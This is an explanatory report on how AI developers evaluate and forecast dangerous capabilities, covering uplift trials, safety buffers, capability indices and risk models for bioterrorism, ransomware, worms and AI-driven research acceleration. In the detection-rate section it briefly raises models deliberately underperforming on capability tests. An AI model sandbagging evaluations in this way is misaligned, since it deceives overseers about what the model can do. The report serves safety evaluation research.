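This uses a software trend as an illustration. Nobody has measured how fast uplift in a laboratory grows, and models that can do software tasks 3.2 times as long won't necessarily help 3.2 times as many novices succeed. The added help could be slight, or large if the older models failed mainly because of a mistake that newer ones no longer make.

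A team of four spent more than a year setting up Active Site's trial. The trial then took nearly eight months from the first session to publication, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Anthropic had run into the same problem, and the resulting uncertainty was one of its reasons for rewriting its safety policy in February. Rerunning a trial on the latest model is also harder than rerunning a benchmark, because researchers need new participants.

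The models in a trial can also change without notice. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model in a cybersecurity study had begun refusing more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Developers could prevent this by giving researchers access to a fixed version, but that version would become outdated during the trial.

### Faster trials and what they lose

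A researcher who co-wrote the laboratory trial proposes, in a piece for METR (2026), running in-depth trials about twice a year, or continuously if developers need constant evidence. Quick benchmarks, which the trials would help validate, would cover the releases in between. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Most of the costs of such trials are fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is cheap. AI companies could pool the funding, and the researcher considers skilled staff harder to find than money.

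A standing trial would need many more people to keep its precision. If Active Site had divided its 153 participants between an internet group and four separate models, each group would have had about 30. Researchers also can't reuse an old comparison group, because people get better at using AI and search engines change. Each new model needs a comparison group recruited at the same time. Active Site let participants use GPT-5 from day 28 of the 39-day trial and Claude Opus 4.1 from day 35. This kept the trial more current, but the result applies to a changing mixture of models. A standing trial also relies on the developer being able to tighten safeguards after release if a later result is worrying, which isn't possible once the weights are published.

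Shorter tasks would produce results sooner. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't using them as well as they could have. The contrast with Active Site's result suggests that computer-based tasks miss much of what stops novices in a laboratory. The two trials also measured different things, and a person can answer more questions correctly but still fail a long procedure at one step.

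When people refuse to work without AI, researchers can compare two models instead. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants used either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that further trains a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone worked on the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks that AI would help with most. But the pilot covered only one task, and it measured the gain over an older model rather than over working without AI.

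Pooling several studies would help with small samples. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a 2025 pilot that was too small to give a statistically significant result, but its data could contribute to a combined estimate. However, the studies differ in their models, tasks and comparison groups, so the combined figure may not describe any current model. Active Site has been running a new study of novices in 2026. MATS's *Active Site*, a description of research projects for fellows, proposes combining its data with earlier studies to predict how participants would have done with a different model. It also suggests building a simulated laboratory, calibrated on real participants, that could test each new model quickly. Researchers would have to check both the predictions and the simulation against new physical trials, particularly for models that make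 different mistakes from those in the data.

Trials with more skilled participants would address a different threat, such as a team of experts working on a new weapon. Experts may get more out of a model than novices do because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. They are also harder to recruit, and the co-author writing for METR points out that success is harder to define for new research than for an established procedure. Such trials also need stricter oversight because the participants could discover something dangerous. A small uplift for experts wouldn't show that novices gain little. The developers in METR's original trial were slower with AI partly because they already knew their projects so well.

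## Can short tests give warning of abilities that take months to show?

Developers who don't have months to test for an ability before a release can try to infer it from quicker measurements. They can watch for an easier ability that should appear first, test the parts of a long task separately, or extend the trend in earlier models' scores. Each method assumes a particular relationship between the quick result and the ability that takes months to show, and researchers have checked some of these assumptions.

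### Precursor capabilities and safety buffers

A precursor capability is an easier ability that developers expect to appear before a dangerous one. Developers test for it at intervals as their models improve, and add safeguards or stop when a model shows it. The gap between the two abilities is the safety buffer, which has to be longer than the interval between tests.

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, called for a test at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", the computing power used in training with an allowance for better methods. It aimed for a sixfold buffer between the precursor and the dangerous ability. Suppose the precursor appears just after a test. By the next test, effective compute has grown fourfold, and the dangerous ability arrives after it grows by a further factor of 1.5. If the real distance is threefold, the dangerous ability arrives before that test.

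Barnett and Thiergart describe three ways this can turn out.

| Outcome | What happens | Order and pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in time | A test finds the precursor while the dangerous ability is still out of reach | The precursor comes first, and the gap is long enough to test and add safeguards |
| Warning too late | Both abilities appear between two tests | The precursor comes first, but the gap is smaller than expected |
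| No warning | The dangerous ability appears without the precursor, or together with it | The expected order is wrong, or one change produces both abilities |

For long projects, it seems fairly safe to assume that the precursor ability appears first, since a model that can carry out a month of work can presumably carry out a day of it. The assumption is weaker when people do part of the work. For example, a model might fail a test that requires completing a laboratory procedure without help, yet still be very useful to a group whose members can do the procedure themselves.

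The size of the gap is harder to defend. If the precursor is tasks that take one working day (8 hours) and the dangerous ability is tasks that take 160 hours, or about a month, the gap is 4.3 doublings. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, a model would complete the 160-hour tasks half the time after about 16 months. But a model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time, only one doubling past the precursor, may already complete 160-hour tasks 9% to 20% of the time, depending on how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. A developer who considers a 10% chance dangerous could therefore have less than four months of warning.

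One change can also produce both abilities at once. Barnett and Thiergart mention better elicitation as a possible cause, and GPT-4 Turbo's gains with Project Naptime show how large such a jump can be. Better training methods also shrink the buffer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a sixfold buffer in raw compute is gone in a year even if nobody trains a larger model. Measuring the buffer in effective compute is meant to correct for this, but the correction is very uncertain because the estimates behind the sixfold figure range from no improvement to fiftyfold.

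A precursor test gives a warning only once, when a model first passes it. After that, it can't show how much of the buffer is left, and models already pass most of Anthropic's quick biology tests. For misuse, a late warning may still be enough, because the developer can withhold a finished model. But withholding a model doesn't keep it from accelerating AI research if the developer starts using it internally before testing it.

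### How far test results trail true ability

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how late a warning comes. They put all dangers on one scale, y, from mild to severe. An AI system has a true level, yₜ, which rises over time. The function r(y) describes how sensitive the available tests are at each level. The testers' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level of danger that any test has detected. Bova and colleagues assume no false alarms, so ŷ is a lower bound on yₜ. They derive

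P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to yₜ

The chance that the tests have detected nothing above level y therefore falls exponentially as the total sensitivity between y and the true level increases. If the sensitivity is a constant k, the estimate eventually averages about 1/k below the true level. Doubling the sensitivity halves this gap but doesn't eliminate it.

For a capability threshold, y is the threshold level, and the formula gives the chance that the testers have not yet noticed the crossing. The table gives this chance for a threshold at level 5 on a scale of 0 to 10. The sensitivities reproduce the results that Bova and colleagues report for their illustration.

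| True level | Sensitivity 2 throughout | Sensitivity 0.5 throughout | Sensitivity 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14% | 61% | 61% |
| 7 | 2% | 37% | 55% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 22% | 50% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 8% | 41% |

When the true level is 7 and sensitivity stays at 0.5, the average estimate is about 5.1, and there is a 37% chance that no test has shown the model to be past the threshold. If ability rises one level per time step, testers who notice the crossing take an average of 1.5 steps to do so, compared with half a step at a sensitivity of 2.

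The last column shows the case where the testers have built few tests above level 6. Their chance of missing the crossing altogether rises from 8% to 41%, but the average delay among the crossings they notice falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because tests that don't detect a crossing early will probably never detect it. A developer who judged its tests by how promptly past warnings came would therefore prefer the set that misses more crossings.

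The delay grows when sensitivity drops just above the threshold. Bova and colleagues expect competition to cause this, since developers who race to release have less time to build harder tests. More capable models may also be harder to test, especially if they underperform on purpose. And if danger rises slowly at first and then steeply, tests that kept up for years can suddenly fall behind. Their simulations suggest dividing the budget between tests near the current estimate and tests at the threshold, because testers who build only the first kind fall further behind, while those who build only the second don't see the model approaching the threshold.

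For months-long projects, r is close to zero because no test that fits into the weeks available can measure ability at that length. Adding more short tests doesn't change this, and the estimate still stops at the longest projects testers can measure. This conclusion doesn't depend on exact numbers, and Bova and colleagues could not work out r for any real set of evaluations. The formula also treats each test as an independent chance to detect the danger, so it overestimates the chance of catching a model that holds back on all of them.

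### Splitting a long task into steps

Testers can assess a model's ability to do longer tasks by testing those tasks in pieces. If a project has five independent steps and a model passes each of them half the time, it finishes 0.5⁵ of its attempts, or about 3%. Measuring that rate directly would take about 32 full-length attempts for every success. But models with the same 50% success rate per try can have very different chances of finishing.

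| Assumption | Chance of finishing all five steps |
|---|---|
| Independent steps, one try each | 3% |
| Independent steps, up to two tries each | 24% |
| Independent steps, up to three tries each | 51% |
| Half of all runs pass each step 90% of the time, the other half 10% | 30% |
| One hidden cause decides every step of a run | 50% |

From the forty failed milestone attempts on "Implement paper", Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the task in one run below 1 in 2,700. They calculated this bound by multiplying the milestones' probabilities together. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that this method is invalid if one hidden cause decides success at every milestone, in which case the forty failures only support an upper bound of about 1 in 11. Such causes are common in practice. For example, whether an agent understands the assignment may determine whether it passes or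 fails every milestone.

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, compared such estimates with true success rates. They ran agents, mostly using GPT-4o, 100 times on each of ten tasks and 100 times on each milestone. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in the expected order, the true rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on one task. When they counted any run with the right final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to successful routes that don't follow the prescribed milestones. They had chosen highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method, so the error is probably larger on open-ended work.

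They also tested a method for tasks that a model can't complete alone. At each step the model proposes several continuations, ranked by the probability the model assigns them, and an expert picks the first useful one. If the expert picks number i on the list, the method multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even picking the top suggestion halves the estimate, so a model that needed no correction over ten steps would get an estimated success rate of about 0.1%. The estimates were too low on every task and correlated little with the real success rates.

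*Imaging-101* (2026) tested coding agents on scientific imaging problems, both on separate functions and on the whole job. In 44 cases the agents' functions failed their tests, but in 11 of those the agents still completed the job because they used errors from the full run to work out what to fix. Those 11 made up most of the 17 successes overall. A tester who predicted success on the whole job by multiplying the results for separate functions would have missed them.

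*Imaging-101* also points to the opposite error, in which testers overestimate what an agent can do. Agents completed 45% of jobs when their plan was correct and 14% when it was wrong. Testers who split a task into milestones give the agent much of the plan, so their estimate leaves out a large part of the difficulty. They also start each step from a clean state, whereas an agent in the third month of a project has to continue from its own earlier work, including mistakes nobody has noticed.

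Evaluators who run a full-length task still need to test its steps separately. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of security agents, Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly failed to obtain something it needed to reuse later, so the test gave little evidence about its ability to reuse it. Someone who ran only the full task would have wrongly blamed the failure on reuse.

The method works best when testers know the right move at every step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a disk-moving puzzle and estimated the success rate per step from a random sample of steps before the expensive full run. The error rate stayed stable as disks were added. Nobody has a list of correct moves for a weapons project. Testers can still use step-by-step results to find out which parts a model is good at, but a low product of the success rates for each step is poor evidence that the model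 cannot complete the whole project.

### How an index combines many benchmarks

A capability index makes it possible to follow a trend after individual benchmarks saturate. Ho and colleagues describe the method behind Epoch AI's index. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵦ(Cₘ − Dᵦ)))

where Cₘ is the model's ability, Dᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty and αᵦ is how steeply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer adjusts all the C, D and α values together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Most models had never taken most of the benchmarks, but the overlaps were enough to link them.

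Only differences on the scale have meaning, because adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to *Frontier Lag*, the index uses each model's highest score on a benchmark. This reduces the effect of weak test set-ups, unless everyone who tested the model used one.

An index built from short tests tracks performance on longer tasks. In Ho and colleagues' data, ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of models' time horizons. The difficulty of very hard benchmarks is harder to estimate. If every model fails a months-long benchmark, its difficulty could be anywhere above the best model's ability. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, which would make a dangerous ability look further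 away than it is.

A single index also hides differences between skills. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A model that is unusually strong in one dangerous field could cross a threshold there while its index was still unremarkable.

### How the forecasts did

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods by fitting them to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The best method used a model's release date to predict its general ability, then used that to predict its benchmark scores, with a typical error of about 8 percentage points. The worst used training compute to predict users' ratings of chatbots, then used those ratings to predict benchmark scores, with an error of about 20 points. Few models were at the frontier in each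 test period, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

They then made a real forecast for January 2026 on SWE-Bench Verified, a software repair benchmark. They predicted 54% for agents with a simple scaffold and 87% for the best available agents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, much closer to the higher forecast. The gap between the two forecasts shows how much scores depend on elicitation. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the simple scaffold had scored about 33% and the best public one 62%.

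Forecasts from the index were too low when progress sped up. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the next year's models. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The error looks larger in Epoch AI's September 2026 data for the index, which leave out models from before 2023. The trend line for models without this kind of reasoning rises by about 6 points a year and would have reached about 144 by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. That gap is almost as large as the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

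Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves by how well each predicted data left out of the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. Recognising such a change quickly is harder. When Ho and colleagues tested a detection method on simulated data without acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average.

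Since reasoning models arrived, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch's trend line projects a score of 168.6 for a record-setting model released on 26 November 2026, with a 90% range of 165.0 to 174.7. By mid-August, the trend line had reached 164.5 and no newer model in the data had beaten Fable 5, so progress was slightly behind the trend but within the range.

Ho and colleagues' forecast has held up well so far. They found ability rising by 0.55 a year on their original scale and gave a formula for converting it into a time horizon. Projecting forward from GPT-5 in August 2025 gives a time horizon of about 41 hours for November 2026, close to the working week that METR's longer suite indicates. The agreement may be partly luck, given how uncertain METR's figure is.

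### Predicting rare outputs from small samples

Testers can sometimes predict harmful answers that never appeared in a test, because a language model assigns a probability to every text it might produce. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), researchers calculated how likely each of 100 to 1,000 test questions was to bring out a particular harmful output. They then fitted a curve to the highest of these probabilities and extended it to the much larger number of questions that users would ask.

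This worked in all the settings they tried, covering outputs about 19 substances. The choice of curve mattered a lot. Their method assumes that the extreme end of the distribution has a particular shape, called a Gumbel tail. A more familiar log-normal curve moderately underestimated the worst questions, so it severely underestimated how often users would ask one.

The researchers mostly measured the probabilities of informative keywords, because the probability of any complete answer is tiny. A months-long project has no keyword that stands for success. It consists of thousands of outputs, with laboratory results and human decisions in between, so testers can't calculate its probability of success from the model alone. The method is useful for other problems, such as estimating how often a model with many users will reveal one dangerous fact.

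### Ranges instead of guarantees

Evaluators who favour forecasting mostly concede that tests of behaviour can't rule out an ability that later techniques might reveal. They aim instead for a probability range. Testers would record the money, labour and computing time they spent on elicitation, measure how much each increase raised the score, and predict the score at ten or a thousand times the effort, allowing for better techniques. If the top of the 95% range for the score an attacker could reach with, say, a million dollars and several years crossed the threshold, the developer would treat the model as if it had the ability. This would give the developer a reasoned basis for the size of its safety margin.

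Sceptics reply that a reliable forecast may be impossible, however useful it would be, because dangerous abilities may not follow smooth curves. Supporters answer that collecting the data would show whether they do, and that erratic scores would be a reason to develop AI more cautiously. This is a fair answer if developers would in fact slow down after such a result.

Another objection is that nobody has defined adequate elicitation, so the range may just be experts' impressions in statistical form. Testers could partly correct for this by checking how far off old forecasts were and widening new ones to match. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart objected that no track record of such forecasts existed, and that dangerous models might arrive after too few generations to build one.

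The short record available for benchmark scores suggests that the published forecast ranges are too narrow. Epoch's 90% range allows for uncertainty in the scores and scatter around the trend line, but not for the chance that the trend itself changes, as it did in 2024. One change in about three and a half years is little evidence, but at that rate about a quarter of one-year forecasts would span a change. If each change made the forecast miss, a nominal 90% range would contain the actual score only about two-thirds of the time.

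Forecasts of elicitation have an even shorter record, and nobody has a set of real weapons projects to check predictions against. A developer can still use a forecast range to decide when to start building safeguards, since starting too early usually does less harm than starting too late. Releasing a model because the top of the range lies just below a threshold is much riskier, since an unexpected speed-up would make the top of the range too low.

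## What can analytical models of risk add?

An analytical model of risk sets out the factors that connect an AI system's ability to an outcome, and gives each one a number or a range. For cyberattacks, the factors could be how many groups attack, how often they attack, how likely each attempt is to succeed and how much damage each success does. A risk model can estimate something nobody has observed, such as the damage attackers would do in a year with an unreleased system, whereas tests record what a system did and trend forecasts extend past scores. Risk models can cover projects that take months, but only because people supply numbers for the factors they can't measure.

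Developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) contrasts a safety case, which follows a particular line of argument, with a risk model, which follows the order of events and is meant to map every scenario. A safety case can cite a risk model's results as evidence.

### A worked example

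Suppose criminal groups break into company networks, lock the files and demand payment. Every number here is invented, and each probability assumes that the group has succeeded at the earlier steps.

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attack | 200 | 300 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of getting in | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 0.5 | 0.6 |
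| Chance of staying unnoticed | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Chance of locking the files | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| **Damage per year** | **$40 million** | **$405 million** |

Without AI, the groups make 400 attempts a year and succeed in 2% of them (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4). These eight successes do $40 million of damage. With AI, the groups make 900 attempts and succeed in 9% of them, or 81. The tenfold rise in damage comes from 1.5 times as many groups, 1.5 times as many attempts by each, and a success rate 4.5 times as high. No single step became more than twice as likely to succeed, so a tester who looked at the steps separately might have thought the AI's help was modest.

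A company can use the same calculation to estimate the value of a safeguard. Detection tools that brought the chance of staying unnoticed back to 0.25 would halve the damage. A capability threshold can't be used this way because it marks only a level of ability.

The next table varies each of four inputs across its own range in the case with AI, while the other three stay at their central values.

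| Input | Range | Damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Groups that attack | 200 to 450 | $270 million to $608 million |
| Attempts per group | 2 to 5 | $270 million to $675 million |
| Chance of staying unnoticed | 0.3 to 0.7 | $243 million to $567 million |
| Damage per success | $1 million to $50 million | $81 million to $4.05 billion |

Damage per success adds far more uncertainty to the total than the other three inputs do. If the ranges for the four inputs are independent 90% ranges, roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the total spans a factor of about 66. Knowing the other three inputs exactly would reduce that factor only to 50, while knowing the damage exactly would reduce it to about 4.4. A developer with the budget for one more study would therefore learn more from insurance claims than from another hacking benchmark.

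That changes if the developer only wants to know by what factor AI increases yearly damage. The increase is about tenfold whether each successful attack costs $1 million or $50 million, so the cost per success, which is the most uncertain input, cancels out. The remaining uncertainty is about attackers and their abilities, and a better test of whether AI helps them stay unnoticed becomes worth having.

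### Published models of misuse

Few risk models for AI exist, and the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a small number of publications as the foundation of the field. One of the most detailed, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) for the research group SaferAI, presents nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from an amateur redirecting invoice payments to a state stealing weapons designs. The models multiply the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. The attack steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' methods under 14 tactics, and the figures for attacks without AI come from incident data, case studies and expert review.

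The models represent an AI system's benchmark performance by the hardest task it can solve. Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks in Cybench by difficulty, and did the same for BountyBench, a set of real software flaws drawn from programs that pay people to find them. They then asked experts to estimate each link in the chain if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. For example, they asked how likely a ransomware group with that AI would be to spread through a small company's network. No data connect solving a benchmark task to succeeding in a real attack, so the experts have to rely on judgement, and a single scenario can require 50 such estimates from each expert.

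Nine cybersecurity experts provided the estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the role of five imaginary experts. On the ransomware scenario, which Claude also estimated, its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates makes such differences much larger. If three quantities are each 70% lower, their product is 97% lower. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's.

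With the best AI of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies, partly because Claude judged that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. The fall was also partly a side effect of the method. Claude often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowers the average if the original range had a long upper tail. Someone who saw only the final figures might have missed this and concluded that AI makes espionage less dangerous.

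The largest increase with the AI of the time was for phishing, in which attackers trick people with false messages. Neither benchmark tests that skill, so the scores can't have contributed much to the result. Murray and colleagues acknowledge the gap and advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They think the models are more useful for comparisons, such as finding which attack steps gain most from AI. The highest level in the models is an AI that solves every task in both benchmarks, so any stronger system would get the same estimate.

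Two risk models from the Centre for the Governance of AI start from the result of an imagined trial instead of a benchmark score. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) considers the risk of a lone attacker starting an epidemic if AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory, and also helps with planning an attack. The model has six factors, including how many people have the skills, how many of those would try and how many people an epidemic would kill. Righetti's central estimate of the yearly chance rises from 0.15% (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%). Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) reviewed the work, and their median estimates were 0.1% and 0.6%.

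In this estimate, the number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to attempt an attack. Much of the uncertainty is about how often trained biologists would want to attack and how deadly the worst epidemics would be, and no test of an AI system could reduce it.

The other model concerns worms, programs that spread by themselves from computer to computer, here to destroy data. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) combine estimates of attackers' capability, their willingness to attack and the damage. They consider an AI that enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working full time for three months, to develop "elite exploits". These exploits take over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. If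 anyone could download such an AI without safeguards, they estimate that expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The 90% intervals around the estimates span a factor of ten to a hundred.

A developer with two weeks before a release can't find out whether its system meets either condition. Both involve trials that give participants three months, and the results would take even longer, as Active Site's did. With a risk model, the developer can work out what such a result would mean, and so whether the trial is worth its cost, but someone still has to run the trial or guess its result.

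The median expert expected AI to meet the worm condition in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2029. Both groups answered before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which was much better than earlier models at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti say that both forecasts now look too late.

### How much does faster coding speed up research?

For AI research, the outcome of interest is the pace of a whole company. The simplest model supposes that AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone. The work as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

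1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding is half the work and AI makes it 8 times faster, the overall speedup is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/8), or about 1.8. Even instant coding would only double the overall speed, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. If AI makes 80% of the work 8 times faster, the overall speedup is 3.3, and at 95% it is 5.9.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks. But when code becomes quick to produce, researchers can choose projects that need a lot of it, such as running ten variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to run. How much they gain depends on how well coding can replace their other work, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, neither kind of work can replace the other, and the formula holds exactly. The higher σ is, the more researchers gain by shifting their time toward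 coding.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. This is a rise in output rather than speed. If the mix of tasks were fixed and half of them were coding, code output could grow only as fast as the output of other tasks, so it couldn't more than double. An eightfold rise therefore rules out a fixed mix, provided the new code is comparable with the old.

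Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, AI speeds up only the coding, and they divide their time to get the most research done. An eightfold rise in code output then implies the following.

| σ | Coding speed-up | Share of time now spent coding | Overall gain per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace other work) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
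| 2 (easy to replace other work) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The gains are nearly equal because a large speed-up that people use only a little produces about as much code as a modest one they use all day. But if coding became twice as fast again, the overall gain would reach only 3.0 in the first row and 5.3 in the last. Data on how researchers now divide their time would show which row is closest to reality, and a company could collect it in a week.

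The count of code is the weakest part of this estimate. In the first developer trial by Becker and colleagues, people wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is longer by a similar factor, the gain per researcher at σ = 1 falls to 1.8 to 2.6. If half of the remaining code also does nothing for research, because it adds product features or tidies up things nobody would have fixed by hand, the gain is about 1.2 to 1.8. The claim that researchers have become more than twice as productive therefore depends on what the new code is for, which Anthropic could check by sampling it.

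A company also needs computing power for its experiments. If labour counts for 55% and computing power for 45%, and computing power stays the same, a 2.8-fold gain per researcher speeds up research by a factor of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. Doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold gain per researcher. For the first quarter, the same calculation gives about 1.6, even though Anthropic's code output was 5.8 times the old level. That result is compatible with Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, which put the acceleration well short of a doubling.

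### Does the acceleration feed on itself?

Faster research produces better AI, which can speed up research again. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model these feedback loops in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in input, and multiply the elasticities around each loop.

In an example with invented values, a 1% gain in capability adds 2% to research labour. Each 1% of labour adds 0.5% to total research effort, since computing power stays fixed, and each 1% of effort adds 0.8% to capability. The product of these three elasticities is 0.8, so an initial gain of 1% leads to a further 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on up to a total of 5%. If the product were above 1, every round would add more than the one before, and the acceleration would sustain itself. When the product is close to 1, small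 errors in the elasticities can change whether the model predicts self-sustaining acceleration. If each elasticity could be 20% higher or lower, the product could be anywhere from 0.41 to 1.38.

A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call their parameter values very loose and a first draft. They are least sure how much improvements in AI speed up algorithmic progress, the discovery of better ways to build and train models. An acceleration could fade for lack of data or computing power, or because AI gets better at research tasks without getting better at much else. The two don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

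Much of the disagreement is about computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how far labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of the model gave divergent results when fitted to the data, so the data did not settle the question.

More recent evidence counts against the extreme view, held by some economists, that research can't speed up much unless computing power grows faster too. After METR's assessment of Anthropic in October, Davidson (2026) argued in *Updates from METR report* that extra labour had already made progress about twice as fast without running into a shortage of computing power. This argument depends on the accuracy of the estimates of the doubling and of labour's part in it. It also doesn't rule out later bottlenecks, as Davidson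 accepts, because a doubling would fit a limit at 2.5 times the old pace just as well as no limit.

The AI Futures Project, which publishes the AI Futures Model of progress toward automated research, seems more confident than Davidson that progress will keep accelerating. Its model combines labour and computing power in roughly the same way as the 55:45 formula. In such a formula, more labour always helps, so the model cannot represent a shortage that stops progress outright. A researcher at METR has published a simplified version that estimates the time until AI research is almost fully automated. The simpler model makes it easier to see which assumptions drive the date, but agreement between the two would be weak confirmation, since one derives from the other. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even if progress doesn't keep accelerating, and considers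 that too fast for society to handle.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) instead compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. If this model is right, early results are a poor guide to later ones. An agent might find a year's worth of easy improvements to a program in a week, then add almost nothing until a better agent replaces it. A company that extended the trend from the first week would greatly overestimate its future pace.

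### How far to trust the results

A risk model can have accurate inputs and still leave out something important. In the ransomware example, attacks become much more profitable. This would attract new groups, and companies that lost more money would spend more on defence, but the model includes neither reaction. Murray and colleagues keep defences constant as AI improves because they think attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Halstead and Righetti think that for worms the effect changes over time, which a single yearly figure would not show. Risk would rise in the first weeks or months after a capable AI's release, before people install patches. After that, it is unclear whether the AI would raise or lower risk, because software companies can use the same AI to remove flaws before they sell a product.

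Some critics would drop the chain and ask experts directly how much damage to expect, since people can take such reactions into account without a formula. But experts who answer one broad question may be imagining different scenarios, and a chain shows which number they disagree about. Halstead and Righetti used both methods. The direct answers put the increase in risk at about three to five times, and the groups broadly agreed on its scale, but they disagreed strongly about how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Agreement on the total is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can reach similar totals from incompatible inputs and because the respondents had all read an early version of the same report.

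Precise figures make these problems easy to forget. Anyone who remembers only "1.0% a year" from Righetti's model has lost the range of 0.15% to 13%, and we will not soon be able to correct the number from experience. The chance of ten years without an epidemic of this kind would be 98.5% if the yearly risk were 0.15%, and 90% if it were 1.0%, so a decade without one would shift the odds between the two figures by only about 9%. Cyberattacks are common enough to provide a better check, but Murray and colleagues point out that victims keep many of them secret and attackers mostly publicise their successes.

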